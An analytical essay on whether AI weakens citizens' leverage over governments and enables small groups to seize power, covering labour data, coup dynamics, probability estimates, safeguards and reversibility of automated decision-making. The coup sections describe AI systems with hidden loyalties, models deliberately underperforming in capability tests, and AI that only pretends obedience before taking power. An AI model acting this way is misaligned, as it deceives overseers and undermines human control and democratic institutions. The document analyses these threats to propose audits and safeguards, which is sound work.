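A fall in labour's share of output could weaken strikes. Suppose workers produce 60% of a country's output, machines produce the rest, and one worker in ten goes on strike. If every worker produces the same amount, nobody replaces the strikers, and the machines and other workers carry on as before, output falls by 6% (10% of 60%) for as long as the strike lasts. If workers produce only 20% of output, the same strike reduces it by 2%.

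It matters somewhat why labour's share fell. Suppose workers produced 60 of a country's 100 units of output, and AI then raised output to 300 while workers still produced 60. Their share has fallen to 20%, but a strike by a tenth of them still reduces output by 6 units. The country can bear that loss more easily than before, because it is left with 294 units instead of 94.

The weakest assumption is that machines keep running during a strike. If the strikers include the technicians who run power stations and data centres, many machines may stop too. The table compares the basic case with two others.

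| Strike | Output lost if workers produce 60% | Output lost if workers produce 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of workers, machines carry on | 6% | 2% |
| 30% of workers, machines carry on | 18% | 6% |
| 10% of workers, half the machines stop | 26% | 42% |

A strike that stops half the machines does more damage in the automated economy because machines produce more of the output. Labour's share of income can therefore fall while some workers gain leverage. But only a few technicians would have this leverage. Most citizens would benefit only if the technicians used it on their behalf, and the government would have a strong reason to pay the technicians well or automate their jobs first.

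The calculation also treats labour's share of income as its share of production. The two can differ, for example when a company with little competition pays its workers much less than they add to its output. Its wage bill would then understate the output lost in a strike.

### What the labour data show so far

The most detailed US evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed its records for 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the 20% of jobs most exposed to AI.

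Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of jobs and grew about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation gives a gap of 15% for July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Employment fell where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and stayed level or grew where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay didn't follow the same pattern, which is some evidence that young people who found jobs kept their bargaining power.

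Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and the gap shrinks when the researchers account for how much education each occupation requires. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Their sample contains few small firms and only firms that survived the whole period.

Remote work is another possible explanation. HCAMag's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* describes a study by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler of 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries. AI exposure and remote work each seem to predict a fall in junior hiring when considered alone, but when Lambert and Schindler separated them, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI largely disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Lambert and Schindler's data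 on remote work and still found a gap. Their records run into 2026, while Lambert and Schindler's end in 2025, so AI's effect may have grown in between, which would fit the widening gap but wouldn't prove the cause.

Canadian data show less sign of an effect. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment grew at similar rates between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. Employment grew by about 5% among people under 30 and 10% among those aged 30 to 49, but exposure to AI made no statistically clear difference in either group. About 12% of Canadian businesses used AI in the latest period, and about 6% of those, or less than 1% of all businesses, said they had cut jobs because of it.

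A later Statistics Canada study reached a similar conclusion about hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. The Bank of Canada also sees no broad change in the structure of the labour market, but it finds that people in jobs exposed to AI have more trouble getting hired.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. But fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

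Even if AI caused the whole US gap, we could infer little from it about how much governments still need their citizens, because people aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce and total employment has kept growing. The gap could matter more later, since fewer beginners today means fewer experienced workers in ten years. Kulveit and colleagues expect employers and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think machines will soon replace.

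Workers can also lose leverage while employment stays steady. An employer that could replace its staff with software within a month may keep them for now, but a threat to strike will worry it less. Researchers could look for this by comparing strikes in occupations that are and aren't exposed to AI, to see whether the exposed workers have begun to win smaller pay rises. Hollywood's screenwriters, whose work is exposed, still won limits on how studios could use AI to write scripts after striking for 148 days in 2023. Much better models now exist, so the next such dispute will be a stronger test of workers' leverage.

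### Pensioners and the power of votes

Pensioners seem to contradict the argument, because most have stopped working, pay less tax than they once did and will never serve in the army, yet politicians rarely dare to cut their pensions. One reason is that they vote at high rates. In the 2024 US presidential election, about three-quarters of citizens aged 65 and over voted, compared with about half of those aged 18 to 24. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security made older Americans more politically active by giving them money, time and a benefit to defend.

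Claimants of the invented benefits agency have even less to withhold. Many have never worked, and a strike by them would cost the government nothing. Parliament pays them anyway because they and their families vote, and because many other people think it is right or know that they could become disabled themselves.

These examples show that people can have political power without economic power while elections work, but not what would keep elections working if hardly anyone had economic power. Pensioners live among workers whom the government still needs, and many of those workers are their children or expect to claim a pension one day. A government that cancelled elections would have to deal with those workers too. The reply is strong against the idea that people lose their political influence as soon as they stop working, but much weaker against the worry that a whole population would lose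 its influence if hardly anyone had economic power.

### Can rights outlast their causes?

Rights can last longer than the conditions that produced them. In the bargain Acemoglu and Robinson describe, poorer citizens accept the vote because it will still protect them after the threat of revolt has gone. Once people have the vote, they can use it to build courts, unions and newspapers that make the vote harder to take away. The fall in the size of armies and Norway's experience with oil both fit this view.

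Rich democracies have also been very durable. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997) found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy collapsed in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. But in most of those rich democracies people earned their income by working, so we can't tell from this finding whether great wealth produced by AI would protect democracy. Nearly all the rich countries that lived on something other than their people's work were oil states, and few of those were democracies.

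In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites may also overthrow a democracy when they have much to gain and little to fear. AI could increase the gains in the way Garfinkel describes, and machines that follow elites' orders could make a coup less risky. The temptation to break the constitution would then be stronger, and we don't know how long habits of obeying it would last. That may depend on whether people notice their loss of leverage early enough to protect their rights in other ways.

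### AI as a source of citizen power

AI could also help citizens make better use of the leverage they have. Page expects AI to let ordinary people check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their earlier statements. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 participants in which people who used AI to research political questions became better at telling true information from false. They improved about as much as people who used internet searches, so AI's advantage may be that it takes less effort.

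Citizens have used simpler software to watch officials for years. In 2016 Brazilian activists started Operação Serenata de Amor, whose program Rosie searches the expense claims of members of parliament and publishes suspicious ones. Researchers could measure citizens' power by comparing how much money politicians repaid after Rosie flagged their claims with how much they repaid on similar claims that nobody publicised. This would be a better measure than the number of suspicious claims Rosie finds, which is weak evidence of that power.

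AI might also make it easier to organise. In the strike calculation, a strike by 10% of workers reduces output by 6% when labour produces 60% of it. If labour's share falls to 20% but better organisation brings out 30% of workers, the loss is again 6%. But a government could also use AI to identify organisers. If only 3% of workers then dared to strike, with labour's share still at 20%, the loss would be 0.6%. Which effect is larger will probably depend on whose instructions the software follows. Page's hopeful scenario depends on AI agents serving each individual's interests and on companies having limited influence over what the agents tell people. Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar also see both possibilities in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025).

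A trial at the invented benefits agency could measure one kind of gain directly. Suppose a charity offers an AI assistant to a random half of the people appealing against a refusal. If 33% of them win, compared with 25% of the others, the offer has raised a claimant's chance of success by 8 percentage points. The charity should repeat the trial after a year or two, because the agency might respond to better appeals by demanding more paperwork. The gain also depends on the government obeying the appeals board, and the trial can't test whether it would still do so if it no longer needed anything from the people who appeal.

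## Estimating the risk that a small group seizes power

A few people could use AI to take power deliberately, and much faster than citizens would lose leverage through gradual changes that nobody intended. Nobody has done this yet, so an assessor can't measure it as they would measure refusals at a benefits agency. They can define the event, work out what would make it possible, check how much of that is already in place, and examine the basis for any estimate of its overall probability.

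### What counts as extreme power concentration

Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the new order becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

The condition about acquiring power excludes cases where someone loses power but nobody gains it, such as the minister whose instructions stop taking effect because nobody can adjust the agency's software. It also excludes tyranny that arose without AI. Almost six billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile of the problem by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

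The disempowerment condition excludes a company that makes a fortune from AI but has little power over most people's lives. Stead and Hobbs mean the disempowerment of most people in the world, so even a brutal coup in a country of ten million would not qualify unless its leaders went on to dominate other countries.

The entrenchment condition excludes seizures of power that people can undo. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher, describes a military coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the soldiers handed power back. The soldiers needed the rest of society to cooperate, and he thinks very powerful AI could replace some of those people. Entrenchment is the hardest condition to judge in time, because a regime that will last ten years may look the same in its first month as one that will last for centuries.

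The world is still far from meeting these conditions. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%.

### Why coups have needed many people

In a military coup, officers use troops to replace the government. In an executive coup, a leader already in office removes the checks on their power one by one, for instance by filling the courts with loyalists. Both have always needed many helpers.

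The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that a military coup depends mainly on what soldiers expect one another to do. Few soldiers want to fight others from their own country, so most try to be on the winning side. Each has to guess what the rest will do, which game theorists call a coordination game. Davidson, who summarises the argument in the AXRP interview, finds it fairly compelling.

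Suppose a garrison commander prefers the elected government but dreads a battle with the country's other garrison. The table gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for her.

| | The other commander backs the government | The other commander backs the plotters |
|---|---|---|
| She backs the government | 2 | −10 |
| She backs the plotters | −10 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the other commander backs the plotters, backing the government is worth 2(1 − p) − 10p on average, and backing the plotters is worth p − 10(1 − p). The two are equal when p = 12/23, or about 52%, so she will join a coup she dislikes once she thinks the other commander is slightly more likely than not to join. If the government's survival were worth 5 to her instead of 2, this threshold would rise only to 58%.

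This is why plotters often declare victory before they have won. It also explains how a minority can succeed. Davidson points out that most soldiers may support the old government without knowing that their fellow soldiers do too, and nobody wants to be the first to say so.

In an established democracy the same logic protects the government, because soldiers expect each other to obey the constitution and a potential plotter expects to be alone. South Korea, a rich democracy, faced such a test in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers avoided using force, lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 against martial law, and Yoon backed down within about six hours. The Constitutional Court later removed him from office. It found that lawmakers could vote so quickly partly because citizens resisted and because soldiers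 and police carried out their orders without zeal.

The risk also depends on how many people a plot needs. If it needs 100 officers and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one refuses. (Officers are not fully independent, since they watch one another.) If it instead needs 100 copies of one AI model, and there is a 5% chance that the model would refuse, the chance of any refusal is still only 5%, because the copies all behave alike. This uniformity can also work against a plotter, who could search for willing human helpers but would find no willing copy of a model that reliably refuses unlawful orders.

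### How AI could replace the helpers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors concerning AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as military planning and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. This was far beyond what AI could do at the time.

One risk factor is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a leader. A president or chief executive could use systems that follow orders to replace people who might refuse. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival hurriedly buys robots that must follow both the law and the head of state, and no one specifies which takes priority if the two conflict. An overseer can ask for that priority in writing, then give the system simulated orders that are clearly illegal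 and record how often it obeys. Testing with orders of disputed legality is harder because it isn't obvious what the system should do. In a constitutional crisis, for example, a court and a president may each claim to have the law on their side.

Another risk is hidden loyalty. A system could appear to serve the army or a ministry while secretly serving someone else, most likely a leader of the company that built it. Forethought judged in 2025 that this would be very hard to do unnoticed, because it took a lot of technical work and produced only basic deception. That could change once AI does most of the work of building AI, since fewer people would see what went into each new model. The overseer can't rely on good behaviour as evidence of loyalty, because a disloyal system would behave well until it mattered. The overseer can learn more by checking who can alter the training data and code,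 whether anyone reviews the changes, and whether independent auditors can inspect everything.

A clean audit may be only weak evidence that an AI system has no hidden loyalty. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of similar systems have one and that an audit would detect half of those. After a clean result, the chance that the system has a hidden loyalty is still about 1%. Auditors can estimate their detection rate by examining test models in which another team has planted a loyalty.

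Disloyal AI systems wouldn't need to be a majority to help a small group seize power. Davidson suggests that 10% of them could be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis, which fits Singh's account of how minorities win. Telling systems to stay out of political disputes could therefore help whoever moves first, even though it may seem safe. Overseers should also test what ordinary systems do when officials disagree about who is in charge.

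The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest AI. If everybody had similar systems, rivals could keep each other in check. But developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they may hold back the most dangerous abilities for good safety reasons. Inside a company, senior executives could demand unrestricted access for themselves, and automation could remove the researchers who now share that access. An overseer can detect this by tracking how long the public and the government wait for a model after its developer starts using it, how many people can use the unrestricted version, and who decides how the company uses its computing power. These records are useful only if the company reports its models' abilities honestly, since a secretly loyal model could deliberately underperform in tests.

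The three factors make one another more likely. A chief executive whose AI workforce obeys him openly could order it to build hidden loyalties into the next models, and exclusive access would make those loyalties harder for outsiders to find. Multiplying separate probability estimates for the three factors, as if they were independent, would therefore give too low a figure.

### The November 2026 estimate

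*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), written under the name nonplus and published through Forethought's newsletter, estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

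Most of this risk involves heads of government. In the most likely scenario, an autocracy pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI. In the other main scenario, the elected leader of a democracy allies with a top AI company. Scenarios in which a company leader acts without a head of government total about 8%. That figure is low mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the threat and could use its powers against the company.

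The 23% applies only if both assumptions hold. Suppose someone gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, gives people a 50% chance of solving alignment. (Both figures are invented.) The chance that both assumptions hold and a small group also takes control is then

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.23 ≈ 0.09

With 95% and 80% instead, the result would be about 17%. Two people can therefore agree completely about politics and still reach estimates that differ by a factor of two because they disagree about technology. Such disagreements are common. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson puts the chance of an intelligence explosion (very rapid advances in AI) within five years at around 50%. That would make 80% for the whole century look cautious. Another analysis, *extreme power concentration a map and research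 directions*, also assumes that alignment is more or less solved, but calls this "a tall ask".

The 9% leaves out futures in which one of the assumptions fails, so it isn't the total risk. For example, Forethought thinks a leader might attempt a coup with AI that only pretended to be obedient. The coup could succeed for a while, until the AI systems took power for themselves. This case would matter a great deal to an assessor because a small group would have ended a democracy, but it wouldn't count towards the 23% because the group wouldn't end up in control of the future.

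The estimate also measures something slightly different from what Stead and Hobbs define. A ruling party of 500 people could permanently disempower everyone else, but it would not meet the "fewer than 25" threshold.

The 23% figure combines one person's gut estimates with a simple model that takes more detailed gut estimates as its input. The model can keep those estimates consistent with one another, but not make them better informed. nonplus acknowledges this and gives wide ranges. There are also no past cases to check the result against.

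The routes can also overlap. A president might team up with an AI company to defeat an autocracy, and the company's leader might then push the president aside. If a forecaster counted that future under several routes and added up their probabilities, the total would be too high. But a list of routes can leave out some that nobody has thought of, which would make the total too low.

The 23% is therefore better read as a sign that one careful person takes the risk seriously than as a measurement. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful, because other people can check the reasons for it. An assessor could also ask several forecasters about nearer events, such as whether any army will deploy autonomous weapons that obey one official without a second person's approval, and see within a few years whose forecasts were accurate.

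### How often rich democracies have coups

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. But Davidson describes coups as very rare in robust democracies. Consistent with this, Przeworski and Limongi found that no democracy above a certain income collapsed between 1950 and 1990.

A record without a single coup does not rule out a substantial risk of one. When something has not happened in n tries, statisticians often use 3/n as a rough upper limit on its rate. Suppose an assessor finds no successful military coup in a hypothetical 2,000 years of records from rich democracies, counting each country's years separately. The true rate could still be as high as 3/2,000, or 0.15% a year, which would give any one country about a 10% risk over the rest of the century. The real risk could be far lower,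 but the record alone can't show that it is.

The record also comes from a time when every army consisted of people. If soldiers' loyalty to the constitution explains the record, we can't use it to judge how safe a country would be after replacing those soldiers with AI.

Executive coups have a worse record than military coups. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades from the mid-twentieth century but gradually changed until most observers considered it authoritarian by 2020. This is a reason to watch elected leaders more closely than generals, and it fits the estimate that most of the risk involves a head of government.

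### Would anyone stop it?

One counterargument is that rivals, courts and governments would resist a takeover, and that AI helps them too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) calls AI a crucial tool of repression but argues that it also helps activists organise, and that autocrats now find it far harder to hide corruption.

The reply is strongest in the case where a company tries to seize power alone. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. To comply, Anthropic shut the models off for every customer until the government lifted the order on 30 June (Gunitsky, 2026, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*). A government that can do this to a leading developer can probably stop that developer from taking over the country, if officials notice the attempt in time.

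The same example is much less comforting if the head of that government is the one seizing power, because the leader would then hold those powers. Courts could rule against the leader, but they depend on officials to carry out their rulings, and an AI workforce loyal to the leader might have replaced those officials. Courts might also act too slowly, since they often take months, whereas South Korea's parliament needed only a few hours.

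Officials who feel threatened by automation can also resist it before it is complete. Gunitsky describes a Chinese system that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. In 2019 local governments began to abandon it under pressure from the officials it monitored.

Gunitsky, writing about an article he published with Bruce Schneier, also doubts that rulers can stop depending on people. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and a ruler can't judge such technical work. The engineers could delay a warning or adjust what the ruler sees. He calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes replaced them. Most autocracies would also have to rent their best AI from foreign companies, which answer to foreign governments. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and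 Lian, 2026, Journal of Democracy) likewise argues that AI has inherent weaknesses as a tool of repression.

This is a good argument about rulers who automate in the next few years, but it becomes weaker if AI learns to maintain itself. Gunitsky doesn't expect that in the foreseeable future, although he met a prominent AI researcher who was convinced it would happen soon. The argument also gives citizens limited reassurance, because the engineers who can betray a dictator are themselves a small, unelected group and may sell their loyalty to another would-be ruler.

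### Safeguards and how to check them

Forethought recommends safeguards for developers and governments. The table lists the main ones and the evidence an assessor could request for each.

| Safeguard | Evidence that it is in force |
|---|---|
| Models refuse to help with coups | Outside testers regularly publish refusal rates, including for the versions that governments use |
| Auditors look for hidden loyalties | Independent auditors can inspect the training data, code and models, and find most of the loyalties that testers plant |
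| Security holds against senior executives | A tester with a chief executive's password can't alter a model or remove its restrictions alone |
| Developers report abilities and computing use | A public body receives the report before the developer starts using a new model widely |
| Several independent groups have access to the strongest AI | The wait between the developer's first use and theirs is short, and the legislature is among them |
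| Armies buy AI from several suppliers | No single model runs most of the autonomous weapons |
| No one person commands enough machines for a coup | Orders above a fixed number of machines require approval from a second official who does not report to the first |

Requiring models to refuse illegal orders should be compatible with the "any lawful use" clauses that the Pentagon now puts in its AI contracts, because a coup is illegal. It is harder to say who decides whether an order is lawful when the president's lawyers have approved it.

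Some of the safeguards conflict. Giving more people access to a model that is very good at hacking makes a coup harder but a leak more likely. Forethought proposes sharing such abilities with several independent bodies but not with the public.

A determined leader could also dismantle many of the safeguards before seizing power. Forethought accepts this, but replies that one person can't remove all of them alone, and that leaders may not think of seizing power unless they see a clear chance. Its researchers posted a summary, *AI-enabled coups*, on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter worried that leaders who fear a coup may put their own allies in charge of AI companies. An assessor should therefore record whether overseers exist, who appoints them, and who can dismiss them.

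American oversight currently falls short of several rows in the table. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. President Trump also signed it. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the commitment recommends internal controls but leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. If a chief executive misused the models, the audit would fall to a board that he might control, and the commitment would not require anyone to tell the government.

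## Checking whether authority can be taken back

Two agencies might use the same software to decide the same kinds of claim, with the same override rate and the same contract. If one could return the work to its staff next month, it has only delegated its decisions, while if the other couldn't do so however much it spent, it has in effect lost them. An assessor can tell the two apart only by finding out what would happen if someone tried to take the decisions back.

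### Delegation and lost sovereignty

In *Unconstrained Sovereignty*, MIT political scientist Grinberg (2025) argues that people often confuse delegating authority with losing sovereignty. The paper describes delegation as relatively easy and quick, with an assured outcome, and even as an affirmation of sovereignty, but a state that has lost sovereignty can regain it only by force. By this test, a parliament that could pass a law cancelling the benefits agency's AI contract would still be sovereign over disability claims, however many of them the software decides.

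Britain's departure from the European Union tests this distinction. Article 50 of the EU treaty lets any member state leave. Dixon (2019) recounts in *Article 50 and Member State Sovereignty* that Germany's Constitutional Court emphasised this clause when it reconciled EU membership with German sovereignty, and that the Czech and Latvian constitutional courts saw it as a balanced process for using a sovereign right to withdraw. Britain used the clause without anyone resorting to force, so on Grinberg's account it had only delegated its authority. But Britain did not leave until January 2020, although Britons had voted to leave in June 2016, and the Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, assumes that productivity will be about 4% lower in the long run than if Britain had stayed.

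The case is harder when recall is legal but too disruptive to carry out. Suppose Parliament could end the agency's contract tomorrow, but most claimants would then wait more than a year for a decision. Grinberg's line still correctly implies that the supplier isn't sovereign, because it has no final authority over anyone, but it doesn't show whether Parliament can use its own authority. If the supplier knows that the government can't accept the delay, it can refuse the government's requests almost as safely as if the government had no right to leave. Parliament would then have lost much of its power over the claims, even though it kept its authority over them.

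How much disruption a government will accept to recall a decision also depends on its reasons. It might accept long delays to stop software that was unlawfully refusing thousands of people, but not to change how the software treats back pain. An assessor should therefore report how long recall would take and what it would cost, as well as whether it is possible. Time is probably the tighter limit, since a government can borrow money faster than it can train caseworkers.

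### Four checks

The table sets out four checks in the order in which an assessor should make them.

| Check | What to measure | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A legal right to recall | Who can end the arrangement, how much notice they must give, and who keeps the records | A statute requires the agency to use the system, or the supplier keeps the claim files |
| Staff able to do the work | How many claims staff can decide correctly in a week without the AI | Staff can't even keep up with urgent claims |
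| A replacement supplier | How many days a second system needs to pass the agency's own tests | The only rival product runs on the same model or the same company's computers |
| Citizens or courts able to force the change | How long it takes from the first well-founded complaint until officials stop the system | Claimants win their own cases and the system keeps running |

An agency can take back authority without passing all four checks. It needs the legal right and either staff or another supplier to take over the work. The last check matters when the people who hold the legal right don't want to use it. An agency that has another supplier without trained staff can choose whose machine decides its claims, but it can't return the decisions to people.

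The checks also help test claims that a loss of authority is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. Someone who says the benefits agency can never take back its authority should be able to name the checks it fails and explain why nobody could fix those failures.

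### A switch-off drill

Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to benchmark their ability to restore human decision-making. That ability depends on keeping human expertise, institutional knowledge and what they call deliberative infrastructure. At the benefits agency, that infrastructure could include the meetings where caseworkers argue about difficult files.

Suppose 200 officers once decided 500 claims each per year, which covered all 100,000 claims. After several years with the AI system, 40 officers remain. If someone switches the system off, those officers can decide 20,000 claims a year, leaving 80,000 undecided.

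The agency could hire 160 new officers, but its experienced officers would have to train them. Suppose training takes a year, each experienced officer can teach eight people, and neither teachers nor trainees decide claims during that year. Twenty of the 40 experienced officers would then be teaching, and the other 20 would decide only 10,000 claims in the first year. Suppose also that the new officers work at half speed in their second year. All these figures are invented.

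| Year after the switch-off | Claims decided | Backlog at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 130,000 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 130,000 |

By the third year the agency has as many officers as it ever had, but they can only keep up with new claims, so the backlog stays at 130,000 and a new claimant waits about 16 months. Forty additional officers would need six and a half years to clear the backlog.

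A planned recall would avoid a backlog if the agency kept the AI running for two years while it hired and trained the new officers. At 50,000 a year each, their wages would cost 16 million over those two years, on top of the 4 million a year the agency pays its supplier. The legal check should therefore compare the notice period with the time needed to train staff. If the contract lets the supplier withdraw after 90 days, the agency has far too little time. Requiring the supplier to continue for two years would prevent the worst of the damage.

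The agency could also reduce the harm of a sudden switch-off by paying every claimant provisionally and checking the claims later. The system recommends refusing a fifth of claims, so most of the money would go to people who would have received it anyway. But the agency would have to ask some of the others to repay it.

The calculation assumes that the 40 officers are as fast and accurate as they were before. To test this, the agency can hide the AI's output from them for two weeks and give them complete files to decide. At their old speed, they should finish nearly 800 claims. If they finish only 480, the agency's capacity without AI is about 12,000 claims a year instead of 20,000. Independent reviewers can then check a sample of the decisions for mistakes. All of the officers should take part, without much warning, because managers would probably pick the best ones if they could choose.

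The number of experienced officers also limits how fast the agency can rebuild. Each can teach eight people a year, so with at least 23 of them the agency can train everyone it needs in one year. With ten it would need two years, and with two it would need three, assuming optimistically that people can teach as soon as they finish their own training. The agency can't rebuild from within if nobody is left who can do the work, though it might still find retired officers or borrow some from another country. Each extra year of training also keeps claimants waiting, so a government could find the delay unacceptable even when recall is still possible.

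### Do people lose skills when AI does the work?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious spots on the screen. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that the doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648). Given random variation, the true drop could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

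The study was not a randomised trial, so something other than AI might have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, and that the extra work might explain the drop. Also, once a centre has AI, somebody decides which patients to examine without it, and those patients may have been less likely to have adenomas.

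A newer study in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the same effect. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but the improvement over the first phase disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had performed the examinations.

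This is limited evidence against deskilling. For the experienced doctors, random variation could hide a fall from about 28% to 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI also didn't help those doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Several of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

Neither study closely resembles the benefits agency. The doctors still performed every examination, and the AI only pointed things out, whereas a caseworker who approves recommendations may stop assessing claims at all. That suggests officials could lose more skill than doctors. Officials also receive less feedback, because a doctor can learn from a laboratory whether a growth was an adenoma, while a caseworker rarely learns that a refusal was wrong. However, officials can make up for some lost skill by looking up rules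 they have forgotten, which is not an option for a doctor who fails to notice a polyp.

The agency would lose more capacity from officers leaving than from the remaining officers losing skill. The Polish doctors' detection rate fell by about a fifth, but the agency has lost four-fifths of its officers. The remaining 40 couldn't decide most of its claims even if they were as good as ever.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models the long-term effects of relying on AI, assuming that people need both practice and some existing capability to learn, and that they forget what they don't use. In this model, dependence on AI can become irreversible beyond a critical threshold. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes an economic model in which people put less effort into learning when AI gives them good answers, and over time this shrinks the community's shared knowledge,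 which depends on that effort. Moderately accurate AI can therefore leave people better off in the model, but very accurate AI can leave them worse off.

These models give a reason to test skills regularly, because an agency could lose skills slowly and then struggle to recover them. They don't show where the threshold lies for any real agency. A yearly drill would give the agency its own evidence, and a fall from 800 claims to 700 and then 550 in successive drills would be a warning whether or not a threshold exists.

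### How quickly can a government replace its supplier?

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives some idea of how long it takes to replace a model. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours, but officials gave their staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Changing the software built around a model, retraining the people who use it and testing the replacement take much longer than signing a contract with another company.

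The 180 days was a deadline, so it shows how much time officials thought they needed or were willing to allow, not how long the work took. It also doesn't show whether the replacements performed as well as what they replaced, and the lawsuits over the government's measures make the episode harder to use as a test. But the Pentagon allowed half a year even though it had money, engineers and several companies eager for its business. An agency that expects to change suppliers in a few weeks should have evidence that it can.

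Half a year might also be too long in a crisis. An article in War on the Rocks argued that states' ability to defend themselves is "increasingly rented from private tech giants". An army that lost its targeting software during an invasion would have to rely on whatever it could start using that day.

The benefits agency could prepare by sending one claim in twenty to a second supplier's system throughout the year. This would cost money, but the agency would know that the second system works with its files and how often the two systems disagree. The agency should also own the claim records, its instructions to the model and its test cases. If the first supplier owns them, the agency may have to rebuild them before another company can start.

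### The Dutch court that stopped SyRI

Officials may be able to take a decision back but prefer not to. In the Netherlands, the law had allowed the government since 2014 to use SyRI, a system that combined tax, benefits, housing and other data to flag people for fraud investigations, and authorities used it in poor neighbourhoods. In 2018 a coalition of civil-society groups sued to make officials take the decision back, and a trade union and two well-known writers joined the case.

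On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had refused to disclose how the risk model worked, so the judges could not check whether it was accurate or discriminatory. They counted this against the government and held that the law did not make SyRI transparent and verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. A court can therefore stop an opaque system without understanding how it works, though not every court will do so, as the failed challenge to COMPAS in Wisconsin shows.

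The groups could also sue on behalf of the public, without having to find someone SyRI had wrongly flagged. But in Albania, the deputies who challenged Diella lost partly because they lacked standing. An assessor should find out who may bring a case, and whether a ruling would stop the system or only help the person who sued. Each tribunal ruling against Robodebt's method covered only one debt, so the scheme continued for years after the first ruling.

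The Dutch government did not appeal and announced that it would stop using SyRI. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports later found that officials had continued to use an adapted version in some neighbourhoods. An assessor should therefore return a year after a court ruling to see what software the agency is running.

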